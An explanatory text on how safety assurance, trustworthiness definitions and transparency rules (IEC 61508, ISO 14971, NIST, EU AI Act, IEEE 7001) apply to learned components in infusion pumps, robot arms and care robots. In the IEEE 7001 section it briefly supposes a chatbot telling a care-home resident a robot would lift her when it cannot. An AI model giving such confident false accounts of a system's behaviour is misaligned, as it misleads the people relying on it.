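# Trustworthiness and Transparency Requirements for AI in Safety-Critical Robotics and Medicine

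## Safety-critical systems and what learned components change

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include railway signals, aircraft flight controls, radiotherapy machines and the emergency stop on a factory press. Computers now run many of these systems, and engineers have established methods for showing, before a system is used, that its software will perform its role. These methods assume that someone has written down the software's behaviour. A *learned component* does not fit that assumption because its behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Medical devices and robots now contain such components. Much of the argument about when an AI system deserves trust, and about what information its makers owe doctors, workers and regulators, starts from this mismatch.

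Two machines serve as examples; their details and figures are illustrative. An infusion pump pushes an opioid painkiller into a hospital patient's vein. Too much of the drug slows the patient's breathing and can stop it. A robot arm packs parts at a bench it shares with a worker, and is heavy and fast enough to break a bone.

### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the pump running faster than the patient can tolerate, or the arm moving at full speed with the worker's head in its path. *Functional safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, instead uses "hazard" for the source of harm, such as the spinning drum of a washing machine, and "hazardous event" for the door opening while the drum spins. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. BSI (2019), the British standards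 body, uses this definition to explain risk management for medical devices. Risk never reaches zero, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

A *safety function* is meant to prevent a hazard or limit its harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to the subject (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a cleaner has to lift to reach the blade. Once the cover rises 5 millimetres, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. This requirement is also a good *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, because a tester can check whether the machine complies using a ruler and a stopwatch.

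The pump and the arm can have the same kind of specification. The pump must never deliver more than 2 millilitres in any 60 minutes. The arm carries a laser scanner, and when the scanner detects any object within 1.5 metres, the arm must stop within half a second.

Both specifications depend on an *operating domain*, the patients, places and conditions for which the system is intended. Two millilitres an hour may be safe for an adult but fatal for a child. The 1.5-metre distance is based on the assumption that people walk rather than run up to the bench. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes identifying such assumptions as often the hardest and most error-prone part of the whole engineering effort.

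Engineers separate verification from validation because of that difficulty. *Verification* checks a system against its specification, and *validation* checks it against what its users need. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, phrases these checks as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" A pump specified to stop at 2 millilitres passes verification if it stops at exactly that volume. If the hospital pharmacy switches to a solution of twice the strength, the pump still passes, but the patient gets a double dose. Bloomfield and Rushby add that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot be, because it depends on judgements about the world outside the machine.

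### Assurance before machine learning

*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, and also the work of producing that confidence. It begins with hazard analysis. In one common method, the hazard and operability study, people who design, run and maintain the equipment review it together part by part, asking what happens if there is more flow than intended, or less, or none. Designers try to remove each hazard they find. Where they cannot, they add a safeguard to limit the harm, which brings hazards of its own. For example, an overdose alarm on the pump can fail, or sound so often that nurses silence it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, designers also try to keep the critical parts small and isolated from everything else. The pump's volume limit might run on its own chip, with a few hundred lines of code, so that faults in the touchscreen software cannot affect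 it.

Engineers then trace each requirement through a software architecture, into modules and into code, and test the modules, their integration and finally the whole system. Lundteigen gives the example of a requirement that software shut down a reactor on high pressure. At the most detailed level, this requirement specifies a particular pressure sensor, wired to a particular channel of a particular input card, and a command to one named valve. In the pump, the 2-millilitre rule becomes a line of code that compares a running total with a limit, and a test that requests 2.1 millilitres and confirms that the motor stops. An auditor can trace a requirement forward to its code and tests, or trace them back to the requirement. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, observes that engineers can justify any value in a conventional program by the requirement that produced it.

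Bloomfield and Rushby split verification into three checks. The specification must match the requirements, the code must match the specification, and any part of the product that no requirement calls for must not cause unacceptable harm. Such parts are common. For example, a programmer who needs only a cosine function may install an entire mathematics library.

For medical devices, this work is part of the risk management process described in ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019). Throughout a device's life, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. Trevino notes in an article on the standard that the analysis covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as correct use, so a pump maker has to consider that a nurse might type 20 instead of 2.0. The standard sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. Manufacturers must set objective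 criteria themselves (ISO, 2019, Scope), so two pump makers can both comply while accepting different levels of risk.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is more numerical. It grew out of an earlier dispute about opaque technology. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers distrusted them. The engineers found relays easy to understand, but worried that software faults could go unnoticed for years and that software was too easy to alter. Industry responded with shared rules for building and checking such software, and IEC published the first edition of the standard in 1998. The standard assigns each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table gives the band for each level, as reproduced by Lundteigen, with the hourly rates converted into years of continuous running.

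| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | About one dangerous failure in | Chance of failure per demand, for rarely used functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

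The hourly rates apply to functions that work continuously or face a demand at least once a year. The last column covers functions that face less than one demand a year, such as a reactor shutdown. The level depends on both how bad the injury could be and how often people are exposed. IEC gives the blade guard SIL 2 in its example. If the arm's stop function also gets SIL 2, the scanner, wiring, controller and brakes together must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A thousand arms running round the clock at this limit would have about nine such failures a year, though each one injures somebody only if a person steps within the arm's reach before anyone notices the fault.

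For hardware, engineers can estimate these rates by counting worn-out relays and broken sensors. Software does not wear out. Its bugs are there from the first day, and the same conditions trigger them every time. The 2025 draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that nobody can in general put a probability on such systematic failures. It still allows a manufacturer to claim the target rate after meeting all the standard's requirements, which rest on industrial experience and judgement. When software contributes to a SIL 2 function, the figure of one failure in a million hours is therefore inferred from how people built and checked the code, not measured. For instance, the 2010 edition discourages features that are hard to verify, such as recursion and pointers, at every safety integrity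 level.

### What a neural network is

Suppose the arm's makers want it to stop for people but not for every passing trolley, so they replace the scanner with a camera and a neural network. The network estimates how likely it is that a person is in the picture, as a number between 0 and 1, and the arm stops when that number is high.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A picture enters as a grid of brightness values, x₁, x₂ and so on. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every value by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum on if it is positive and zero if it is not:

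output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on until one number is left. The weights determine everything the network does, and no person chooses them. They start out random. Engineers collect thousands of pictures, each labeled "person" or "no person". A training program runs a picture through the network, measures the error E between the output and the label, and uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. It replaces each weight w with w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. After many passes through the pictures, errors become rare. The engineers then test the network on pictures they kept out of training, freeze the weights and install it.

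A learned pump works on the same principle. Its network takes in the patient's breathing rate, blood oxygen and earlier doses, and outputs the drug rate for the next minute. The network is trained on records of past patients, including the drug rates that clinicians chose.

Both machines offer benefits, since the arm makes fewer unnecessary stops and the dose adjusts to the patient. Lundteigen grants that training can prepare a system for more situations than its designers first had in mind, which can make it safer. However, it is hard to show that training has made a system safer.

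### Where the old method fails

With a learned component, the first thing engineers lose is a complete written requirement. They can fully specify "any object within 1.5 metres" but not "a person", because nobody can write down which patterns of brightness make up a person who is crouching, half hidden behind a crate, or reaching in with one gloved hand. The training pictures have to define a person instead, and Dstl describes training data as expressing requirements only partially. If none of the pictures shows somebody in a wheelchair, the specification has a gap that no reviewer will find by reading a document. The pump has a similar problem. Its makers can state the outcome they want, pain relief without dangerously slow breathing, but not the right rate for every combination of readings. Their data also record whatever the clinicians did, including their mistakes.

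Engineers can check some learned components against a mathematical definition of correct behaviour. Terrier gives the example of a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Such definitions are most lacking for perception and clinical judgement, the tasks where learning is most useful in robots and medical devices.

Learned components also make tracing harder. An engineer can trace the figure 1.5 in the scanner's software to a calculation about walking speed and stopping time, but can't do the same for a weight of 0.0371 in the network's ninth layer. Terrier calls it generally impossible to trace such a value to an initial requirement, both because training leaves no usable trail and because nobody stated the task precisely enough to begin with. Bloomfield and Rushby put the number of weights in the millions or even billions. Their check for harmless leftovers can't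 be applied either, since nobody can separate the weights that serve the requirement from those that are there by accident. Conventional methods still work on the ordinary program that carries out the multiplications, but they can show only that the arithmetic is right, not that the arm will stop.

Learned components are also harder to repair. A programmer who finds a bug in the pump's volume limit can change one line and rerun the tests that cover it. Engineers who find that the arm fails to detect crouching workers add pictures of them to the training data and retrain, which may change every weight. Dstl advises retesting after any change to the data, algorithm or hardware. Hardware is included partly because a robot's onboard computer is often smaller than the one used for training and may store numbers less precisely.

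The remaining failure concerns the operating domain. When a machine that follows written rules leaves its domain, its specification becomes wrong but its behaviour stays the same, whereas a learned component can start to behave differently. If the arm was trained on pictures from a bright factory where everyone wore orange vests, it may miss people in a dim factory where they wear grey overalls, even though no part has broken and no code has changed. A pump trained on data from patients with healthy kidneys can fail in the same way on a ward where patients clear the drug slowly. Dstl stresses that high-quality data do not help if they describe the wrong place. Even data that matched the site at installation can stop matching it as the patients or the lighting change.

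All this also undermines the integrity level. The failure rate claimed for software rested on a process of specifying, reading and tracing, most of which did not happen for the network. Testing cannot easily fill the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, with no other knowledge of a system, n hours without a failure give about a 50% chance that the next n hours will also be free of failure. By this rule, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rate for catastrophic failures in airliners, would take around 115,000 years of operation without a failure. Supporting the upper edge of SIL 2 would take a million hours, which a hundred arms could log in about fourteen months, provided that the test sites resemble the places of use and nobody retrains the network in the meantime.

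Standards bodies have begun to respond. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI. That edition is still in force. Voting on its successor closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The IEC draft sorts AI software into three classes. It covers class I directly, and class II only together with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it provides integrity levels for the hardware but nothing for the software. For medical devices, ISO (2026) published guidance in June on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to the summary of BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, the guidance covers training data, bias, model drift and devices that continue learning in use. It applies to the learned pump but excludes large language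 models and generative AI, and so does not cover a chatbot that advises nurses on doses.

Engineers can also respond through the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of approaches. At one end, designers place no trust in the learned component and surround it with simpler parts that they can assure by the old methods. At the other, they try to assure the learned component itself. The guarded design suits the pump because the 2-millilitre ceiling can stay in place around the network as ordinary code, although a rate below the ceiling can still be too much for a frail patient. The arm is harder to guard because the obvious simple guard is the laser scanner, which would make the arm stop for trolleys again.

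## What it means for a system to be trustworthy

Trust is an attitude people have towards something they depend on, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself and of the people answerable for it. Trust can increase without any improvement in trustworthiness. If the robot arm's makers gave it a friendly voice, workers might trust it more, but it would still fail to detect just as many people. People can also withhold trust from a system that performs well. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the research network Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), mentions an autonomous robot that removed pig gallbladders with 100% accuracy, while the public's answer to such machines was still "not yet". That reluctance may be reasonable, since a perfect record on pigs is limited evidence about human patients.

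Trust is hard to measure because it is partly emotional. According to RAi UK, practitioners often use substitutes such as user engagement and customer complaints, but high engagement doesn't show that people are right to use a system. Some definitions of trustworthiness have a similar weakness. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) defines a trustworthiness quality as one that, in stakeholders' view, promotes reliance or enables adoption. A friendly voice would meet this definition if stakeholders thought it encouraged people to rely on the system. To guard against this, the paper adds that trustworthiness itself comes from objective assessment against suitable standards.

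*Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its performance warrants. Suppose the learned pump proposes a drug rate, which a nurse can accept or recalculate. On the surgical ward, 1 proposal in 1,000 is dangerously high. On the kidney ward, where patients clear the drug slowly, 1 in 50 is. A nurse who accepts every proposal lets through 20 dangerous rates per thousand on the kidney ward. If she recalculates every proposal, she does a thousand calculations on the surgical ward to catch one error, which may not be the best use of her time. Calibrated trust means being more suspicious on the kidney ward, which she can do only if someone has measured both error rates and told her. A later section covers experiments on over-reliance, which test how well people do this in practice.

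### Four definitions compared

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a joint vocabulary from the two standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". "Verifiable" here includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. The document gives fifteen qualities as examples, from accuracy and safety to privacy and usability, and notes that which ones matter depends on the product and its context. The definition leaves open whose expectations count, so someone has to decide. With a pain-relief pump, for example, the patient wants pain relief, the nurse wants few false alarms, and the hospital wants to free up staff.

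*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such a system is valid and reliable; safe; secure, and able to recover from attacks and faults; transparent, with somebody accountable for it; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias controlled. Validity and reliability form the base, since a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy. The European Commission's expert group on AI published seven requirements in 2019. Chance and colleagues list them as human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

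Engineers had an older word, *dependability*. Avizienis and colleagues, as summarised by Chance and colleagues, divide it into availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences), integrity (no improper alterations) and maintainability (ability to undergo repairs and modifications).

| Definition | Distinctive entries | No entry of its own for |
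|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Verification as part of the definition; usability; authenticity | Fairness, explainability |
| NIST | Validity as a precondition; explainability separate from transparency | Human oversight, maintainability |
| EU expert group | Societal and environmental well-being | Usability, maintainability |
| Dependability | Maintainability | Fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight |

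Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. ISO/IEC has no entry for human oversight either, but it defines "controllability" as the ability of a person or other outside agent to intervene in the system's functioning. Other gaps are real. For example, a pump could be highly dependable on average while overdosing one ethnic group more often than another, and assessing the five dependability attributes would not reveal the difference. Chance and colleagues criticise dependability for neglecting ethics and verifiability. They also criticise a rival list of ethical principles (doing good, avoiding harm, preserving human choice, justice and being easy to understand) for leaving out whether the system works. That omission seems worse for a machine that can injure someone, because a pump that delivers the wrong dose fails the patient however fair and well explained it is.

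The NIST list may also change. The web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Fairness seems the entry most likely to change, since version 1.0 explains it partly in terms of equality and equity. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment, as the "SI Risk Management Framework". According to NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, SI stands for "super intelligence", a term the agency is adopting under an executive order of 29 September 2026.

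### The responsibility objection

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to call any machine trustworthy. Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), argues that we can trust, in the full sense, only someone who is capable of goodwill or whom we can hold responsible. If a shelf collapses after a carpenter promised it would hold, the carpenter has let its owner down and owes her an answer. She may be annoyed at the shelf, but it has not betrayed her. On this view, people merely rely on AI, as they rely on shelves. Ryan also warns of a practical danger, that calling AI "trustworthy" can draw responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

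The philosopher Onora O'Neill, writing about public life, argues that more trust is a poor goal, and that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. For her, trustworthiness involves honesty as well as competence and reliability. A medical pump can be competent and reliable in a sense, but unlike its manufacturer, it has made no promises that it could keep or break.

Engineers can reply that they mean something narrower by "trustworthy". Avizienis and colleagues described dependability in 2004 as delivering a service that people can justifiably trust, which amounts to reliance backed by evidence. This does not require believing that the pump has good intentions. The reply seems good enough to justify keeping the word, but it does not address Ryan's worry about blame, and the standard vocabulary leaves room for that worry. ISO/IEC describes a system's accountability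 as the property that actions can be traced to whatever performed them. In governance, accountability is an obligation to account for one's activities and accept responsibility for them. A log showing that the pump raised the dose at 3 a.m. provides the traceability, but only a company, a hospital or a person can take on the obligation.

ISO/IEC applies "trustworthiness" to organisations as well as products, so a hospital can ask both whether the pump works and whether its maker will take responsibility for it. However, RAi UK points out that different organisations often build the components of one AI system, which complicates liability. If one firm supplies the pump's network and another its sensors, each may blame the other for an overdose.

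### Three hard cases

The definitions differ on whether a network that finds 98% of pneumonias on chest X-rays but gives no reasons is trustworthy. NIST counts accurate but opaque systems as undesirable. Under the dependability attributes, the lack of reasons doesn't count against the network. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the answer depends on what doctors expect. If they expect only correct diagnoses, a good trial could verify that without anyone looking inside the network, but if they also expect reasons, the network fails.

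Opacity matters most when the trial may have missed something. A network can score well by taking a shortcut, such as recognising the portable X-ray machine that staff wheel to the sickest patients. Tests in the same hospital would not reveal this, and the score could fall sharply in a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. More generally, NIST says it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, and to keep checking as it changes. This suggests treating opacity mainly as a weakness in the evidence. Good results from many different kinds of hospital would make up for some of it, but a doctor deciding about one unusual patient would still not know the reason for that patient's result.

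A network might miss a quarter of pneumonias while its maker publishes its training data, its error rates for each age group and its known failures. NIST also calls transparent but inaccurate systems undesirable. This one can still pass the ISO/IEC test, because a radiologist who has read the documents expects it to find three pneumonias in four, and it verifiably does. A maker could therefore meet the definition by lowering expectations. This can be reasonable, since the network might be useful as a second reader that catches some of the cases a radiologist misses. It would be trustworthy in that role but dangerous as the only reader, so calling it trustworthy means little without stating the use.

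The last case is an arm whose scanner stops it for anything within 5 metres. It never hits anyone, but it rarely packs a box. It meets ISO/IEC's definition of safety, which requires only that the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. But it lacks availability, and it fails the most basic requirement on NIST's list because it does not do its job. It meets the worker's expectations but not the factory's. It may also become dangerous, because an impatient supervisor could switch the scanner off.

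*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) notes that a robot can cause harm by stopping while it is balancing, carrying a load or supporting a person. Depending on the task, the least dangerous response might be to set the load down, retreat slowly or hand control to a human. The pump has a milder form of the same problem, since stopping it protects the patient's breathing but leaves the patient in pain.

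### Why a list of qualities is not a specification

Qualities on the same list can conflict, as the arm's safety and availability do. According to NIST, accuracy can also conflict with robustness or interpretability, and interpretability with privacy. Protecting privacy can also reduce accuracy when data are scarce. If only four patients in the pump's training data had a rare kidney disease, deleting the diagnosis would protect their identity but might also remove the only clue that such patients need less of the drug.

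NIST acknowledges that analysing such trade-offs does not settle them, and says the choice depends on the values at stake in each context. It also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. This is a useful warning against averaging scores, because an excellent privacy score should not offset a lethal dose. But it is incomplete as a decision rule, because NIST also accepts that some characteristics matter little in some settings, so somebody has to decide which weaknesses count.

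Even without conflicts, engineers could not tell from the list what to build, nor testers what to check. Unlike the original arm's half-second stopping rule, "the arm must be robust" is not a specification, because it leaves out what may vary, by how much, and how much worse the arm may perform as a result. A usable version might require the camera to detect 999 of every 1,000 people who come within 1.5 metres, in any light from 100 to 1,000 lux, whether they are standing, crouching or in a wheelchair.

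Strict requirements can be impossible to meet. No controller can guarantee that a robot arm will never touch a person, because a worker can walk into the arm while it is still. The specification needs either an assumption about how people move or a narrower guarantee, such as a limit on the arm's speed at contact.

Fairness can be defined in more than one way. Suppose an alarm on the pump detects 90% of patients who are about to develop breathing trouble and goes off falsely for 10% of the others, with the same rates in two groups of 1,000 patients. In one group, 100 patients are heading for trouble, so the alarm gives 90 true warnings and 90 false ones, and half of all warnings are real. In the other group, only 10 are, so it gives 9 true warnings and 99 false ones, and about 8% are real. The alarm is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means that a warning is equally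 likely to be real in both groups. When the risk of trouble differs between groups, no alarm that ever goes off falsely can meet both definitions. The pump's makers therefore have to state in the specification which kind of fairness they are aiming for.

Chance and colleagues hold that trustworthy behaviour must be specified before it can be verified. They consider methods for checking functional correctness relatively mature, but find too few standards and measures for qualities such as fairness. Where standards are missing, they recommend that stakeholders and experts in the field define and prioritise the relevant qualities. After reviewing several large research programmes, RAi UK similarly concludes that people still have to connect principles to measurable factors by hand, one case at a time.

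### Graded levels for robots

Yang and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no label with levels for robots and other "embodied" systems, meaning AI that acts through physical hardware. They define trustworthiness as "sustained safe success", so a robot has to do its task as well as avoid harm. Their main measure is the *safe-success rate*:

safe-success rate = trials completed without an unacceptable violation ÷ all trials

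The remaining trials are *safe failures*, *unsafe successes* (the robot finishes the task but breaks a safety rule) or *unsafe failures*. Safe failures are divided into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions, which reveals when a robot arm stops more than it needs to.

Suppose each version of the arm attempts 1,000 boxes. With the laser scanner it packs 600 safely and stops 400 times, 390 of them for trolleys. With the camera it packs 985 safely, stops 12 times, and packs 3 while moving at full speed within reach of a worker. The camera version has the higher safe-success rate, 98.5% against 60%, but it is also the only version that endangered anyone. For this reason Yang and colleagues want evaluators to report all four outcomes, along with the severity of each violation and the worst result observed.

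| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim of trustworthiness, however impressive the demonstrations |
| T1 | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, under continuous human supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills with monitoring, and a human ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, including recognising when to stop or ask for help |
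| T4 | Several tasks, and handling foreseeable failures without an immediate human response |
| T5 | Keeping the claim justified as tasks, models and working conditions change |

Assessors would rate a system on its capability, its safety, the engineering of the whole machine, the evidence, and how its operators govern it in use. The system's overall level cannot exceed its weakest safety-critical rating, which turns NIST's remark about weak characteristics into a rule. A robot with a very general model could stay at T1 because nobody controls its updates. A simple industrial machine with a narrow, thoroughly validated job could support a T4 claim.

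The proposal also ties trustworthiness to a particular configuration, task and place. The arm might reach T3 for packing cardboard boxes at one bench and have no established level for packing glass bottles at the next. The arm can also lose a level, for example if its monitoring fails or an incident remains unresolved.

The levels are not defined numerically. Yang and colleagues describe the scale as an analytical tool, not a certification scheme, and leave thresholds, acceptable risk and required evidence to standards for each field. Until those standards exist, two competent assessors could give the same robot arm different levels, so buyers should not treat "T3" as a standardized rating like "SIL 2".

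## What transparency requires, and for whom

*Transparency* means giving a particular group the information it needs about a system to do its task. A nurse needs information about the pump to adjust her trust in it, and an assessor needs information about the robot arm to rate it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI included transparency, but criticises each for defining it loosely and in its own way. Some of this vagueness comes from using one word for four things: telling people that AI is in use; documenting its data, performance and limits; recording what it did; and showing how it reached an output.

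### Four forms of transparency

*Disclosure of use* matters most to patients and bystanders, who usually did not choose the system. A patient who knows that software sets her opioid infusion rate can ask who is monitoring it, and a visitor who knows that the cart in the corridor steers itself can stand aside. This information is easy to provide, but it does not show whether the machine is safe.

*Documentation* serves the people who decide whether and how to use a system, such as clinicians, operators, hospital purchasing committees and regulators. A common format is the *model card*, a short standard description of a trained model, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A card for the learned pump might state that the pump is for adults after surgery, that its training data came from 40,000 patients in three hospitals, and that nobody has tested it on children. It would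 also give the two error rates the nurse needs, 1 in 1,000 for surgical wards and 1 in 50 for kidney wards. A regulator would also want the test reports behind those numbers.

*Records* show what a system did on a particular occasion. Accident investigators depend on them, and hospitals and regulators can combine them to see how a system performs in use. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives an example from Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. Medicare is testing AI that screens requests for treatment before the programme agrees to pay. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Review by clinicians raised the figure to 84%, reversing more than half of the AI's non-approvals. According to the post, the public knows this only because officials kept records and a campaign group sued to obtain them.

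*Insight* into how a system reached an output can help a clinician with an unusual patient, or an investigator who knows what happened but not why. It is the hardest form of transparency to provide for a neural network, because a person can inspect every weight and still not understand the output. The next section covers whether explanations help people catch errors.

These forms cannot replace one another. After an overdose, investigators can tell from a log, but not from the card's figure of 1 in 1,000, whether the pump or a nurse set the rate. But even a perfect log from the surgical ward contains no evidence about children.

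### Logs and instructions under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its transparency duties on *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example, and the learned pump would very likely count too. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text as lawmakers amended it in July 2026. The duties do not yet apply to medical devices; the section on medical regulators gives the dates.

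Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risky situations or substantial changes to the system, support the maker's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Article 12 has no such list for pumps or surgical robots, so their makers have to work out which events matter. A pump log that records only alarms would lack the breathing readings an investigator might need from a night when no alarm sounded.

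Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its *deployer*, the organisation using it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply instructions for use that contain at least:

- the maker's identity and contact details;
- the intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that testing supports, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
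- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- any changes to the system that the maker planned in advance;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance the system needs.

Other items carry a qualifier such as "where applicable" or "when appropriate". These include information that helps explain an output, details of the training and test data, how to collect and read the logs, and performance for specific groups of people. The nurse on the kidney ward needs the last of these. If the pump's maker knows about the 1-in-50 error rate there, it should have to include it in the instructions, because the duty to state known risks is unqualified. If the maker never measured the error rate on that ward separately, the outcome depends on whether the problem was foreseeable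 and whether a breakdown by group was "appropriate", and both points are open to dispute.

The instructions go to the hospital, not the patient. Article 26 requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring, makes or assists decisions about them. This duty does not cover systems that count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Article 50 has separate rules for AI that interacts directly with people.

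Articles 12 and 13 do not apply directly to products under the laws in Section B of the Act's Annex I, which matters for some robots. For products under the laws in Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where an equally protective product law can limit the Act's requirements.

### Principles for medical devices

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint, non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask makers to consider who needs information, why they need it, what it should contain, and where, when and how to provide it.

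The audience for the principles is wider than in Article 13, since it includes patients as well as the people who use or choose a device. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024), a paper by FDA staff, similarly counts patients, caregivers, clinicians, regulators and those who pay for care among the decision makers. The information covered by the principles includes the device's intended use, its performance, known biases and gaps in its data, and its logic when that is available. An accurate device can therefore meet the principles even if nobody can explain its logic.

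Where and when information appears matters as well as what it contains. A warning about kidney patients on page 40 of the pump's manual discloses the risk, but the same warning is much more likely to change the dose if it appears on the pump's screen when a nurse enters a patient with poor kidney function.

### IEEE 7001 and a fall in a care home

The IEEE 7001-2021 standard is intended to make transparency measurable across autonomous systems, from robots to diagnostic software. Winfield and colleagues, who describe the draft standard, identify five groups with different needs: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 to 5. An assessor checks whether the feature required at each level is present, but does not score the quality of the information.

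Compliance requires only level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a user manual and no other form of transparency would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want makers to report the level for every group.

Suppose a company is designing a care robot that helps residents of a care home stand up and walk to the bathroom. It uses a camera and a neural network to judge when a resident is standing. The company might set these levels:

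| Group | Level | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 3 and 4 | A manual, and answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?" |
| Public and bystanders | 2 | Signs that it is a machine, visible sensors, and information about what it records |
| Certifiers | 3 | A description of the system and its validation, and a simulation |
| Investigators | 4 | A log of sensor readings, commands, movements, decisions and reasons |
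| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails |

Winfield and colleagues give the example of a resident who asks what the robot would do if she fell down, and learns that it would call for help but not lift her. In 2021, they considered such answers beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models now produce fluent answers easily, but the draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour. A chatbot without access to the robot's control software could give a fluent answer that the robot would lift her, when it cannot.

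One morning staff find a resident on the floor with a broken hip. She does not remember what happened. Her family blames the robot, and a carer thinks she tripped on the rug. The robot carries an *event data recorder*, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which contains these entries:

| Time | Entry | Required from |
|---|---|---|
| 07:42:03.0 | Resident presses "walk to bathroom" | Level 2 |
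| 07:42:04.6 | Force on handles: 15 newtons | Level 2 |
| 07:42:04.8 | Decision: start walking | Level 3 |
| 07:42:04.8 | Reason: resident standing, score 0.91 | Level 4 |
| 07:42:05.0 | Wheels start | Level 2 |
| 07:42:05.7 | Force on handles: zero | Level 2 |
| 07:42:05.9 | Decision: stop. Reason: grip lost | Levels 3 and 4 |
| 07:42:06.3 | Wheels stop | Level 2 |

At level 1, the investigator would have only a recording of the scene, which shows the resident halfway out of her chair when the robot moves off and so rules out the rug. The level 2 entries show that she pressed the right button, that she had put barely any weight on the handles, and that the wheels stopped 0.6 seconds after she let go. Level 3 shows that the software started the wheels, which rules out an electrical fault. Level 4 shows that the network misclassified the half-seated resident as standing. The investigator can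 now recommend a change, such as a rule in ordinary code that the robot must not move until the handles carry enough weight.

Engineers cannot tell from the log why the network gave a score of 0.91. To find out, they would need the saved camera pictures and the exact version of the network that was running, so that they could repeat the calculation and vary the picture. They might find that a long dressing gown hid her bent knees.

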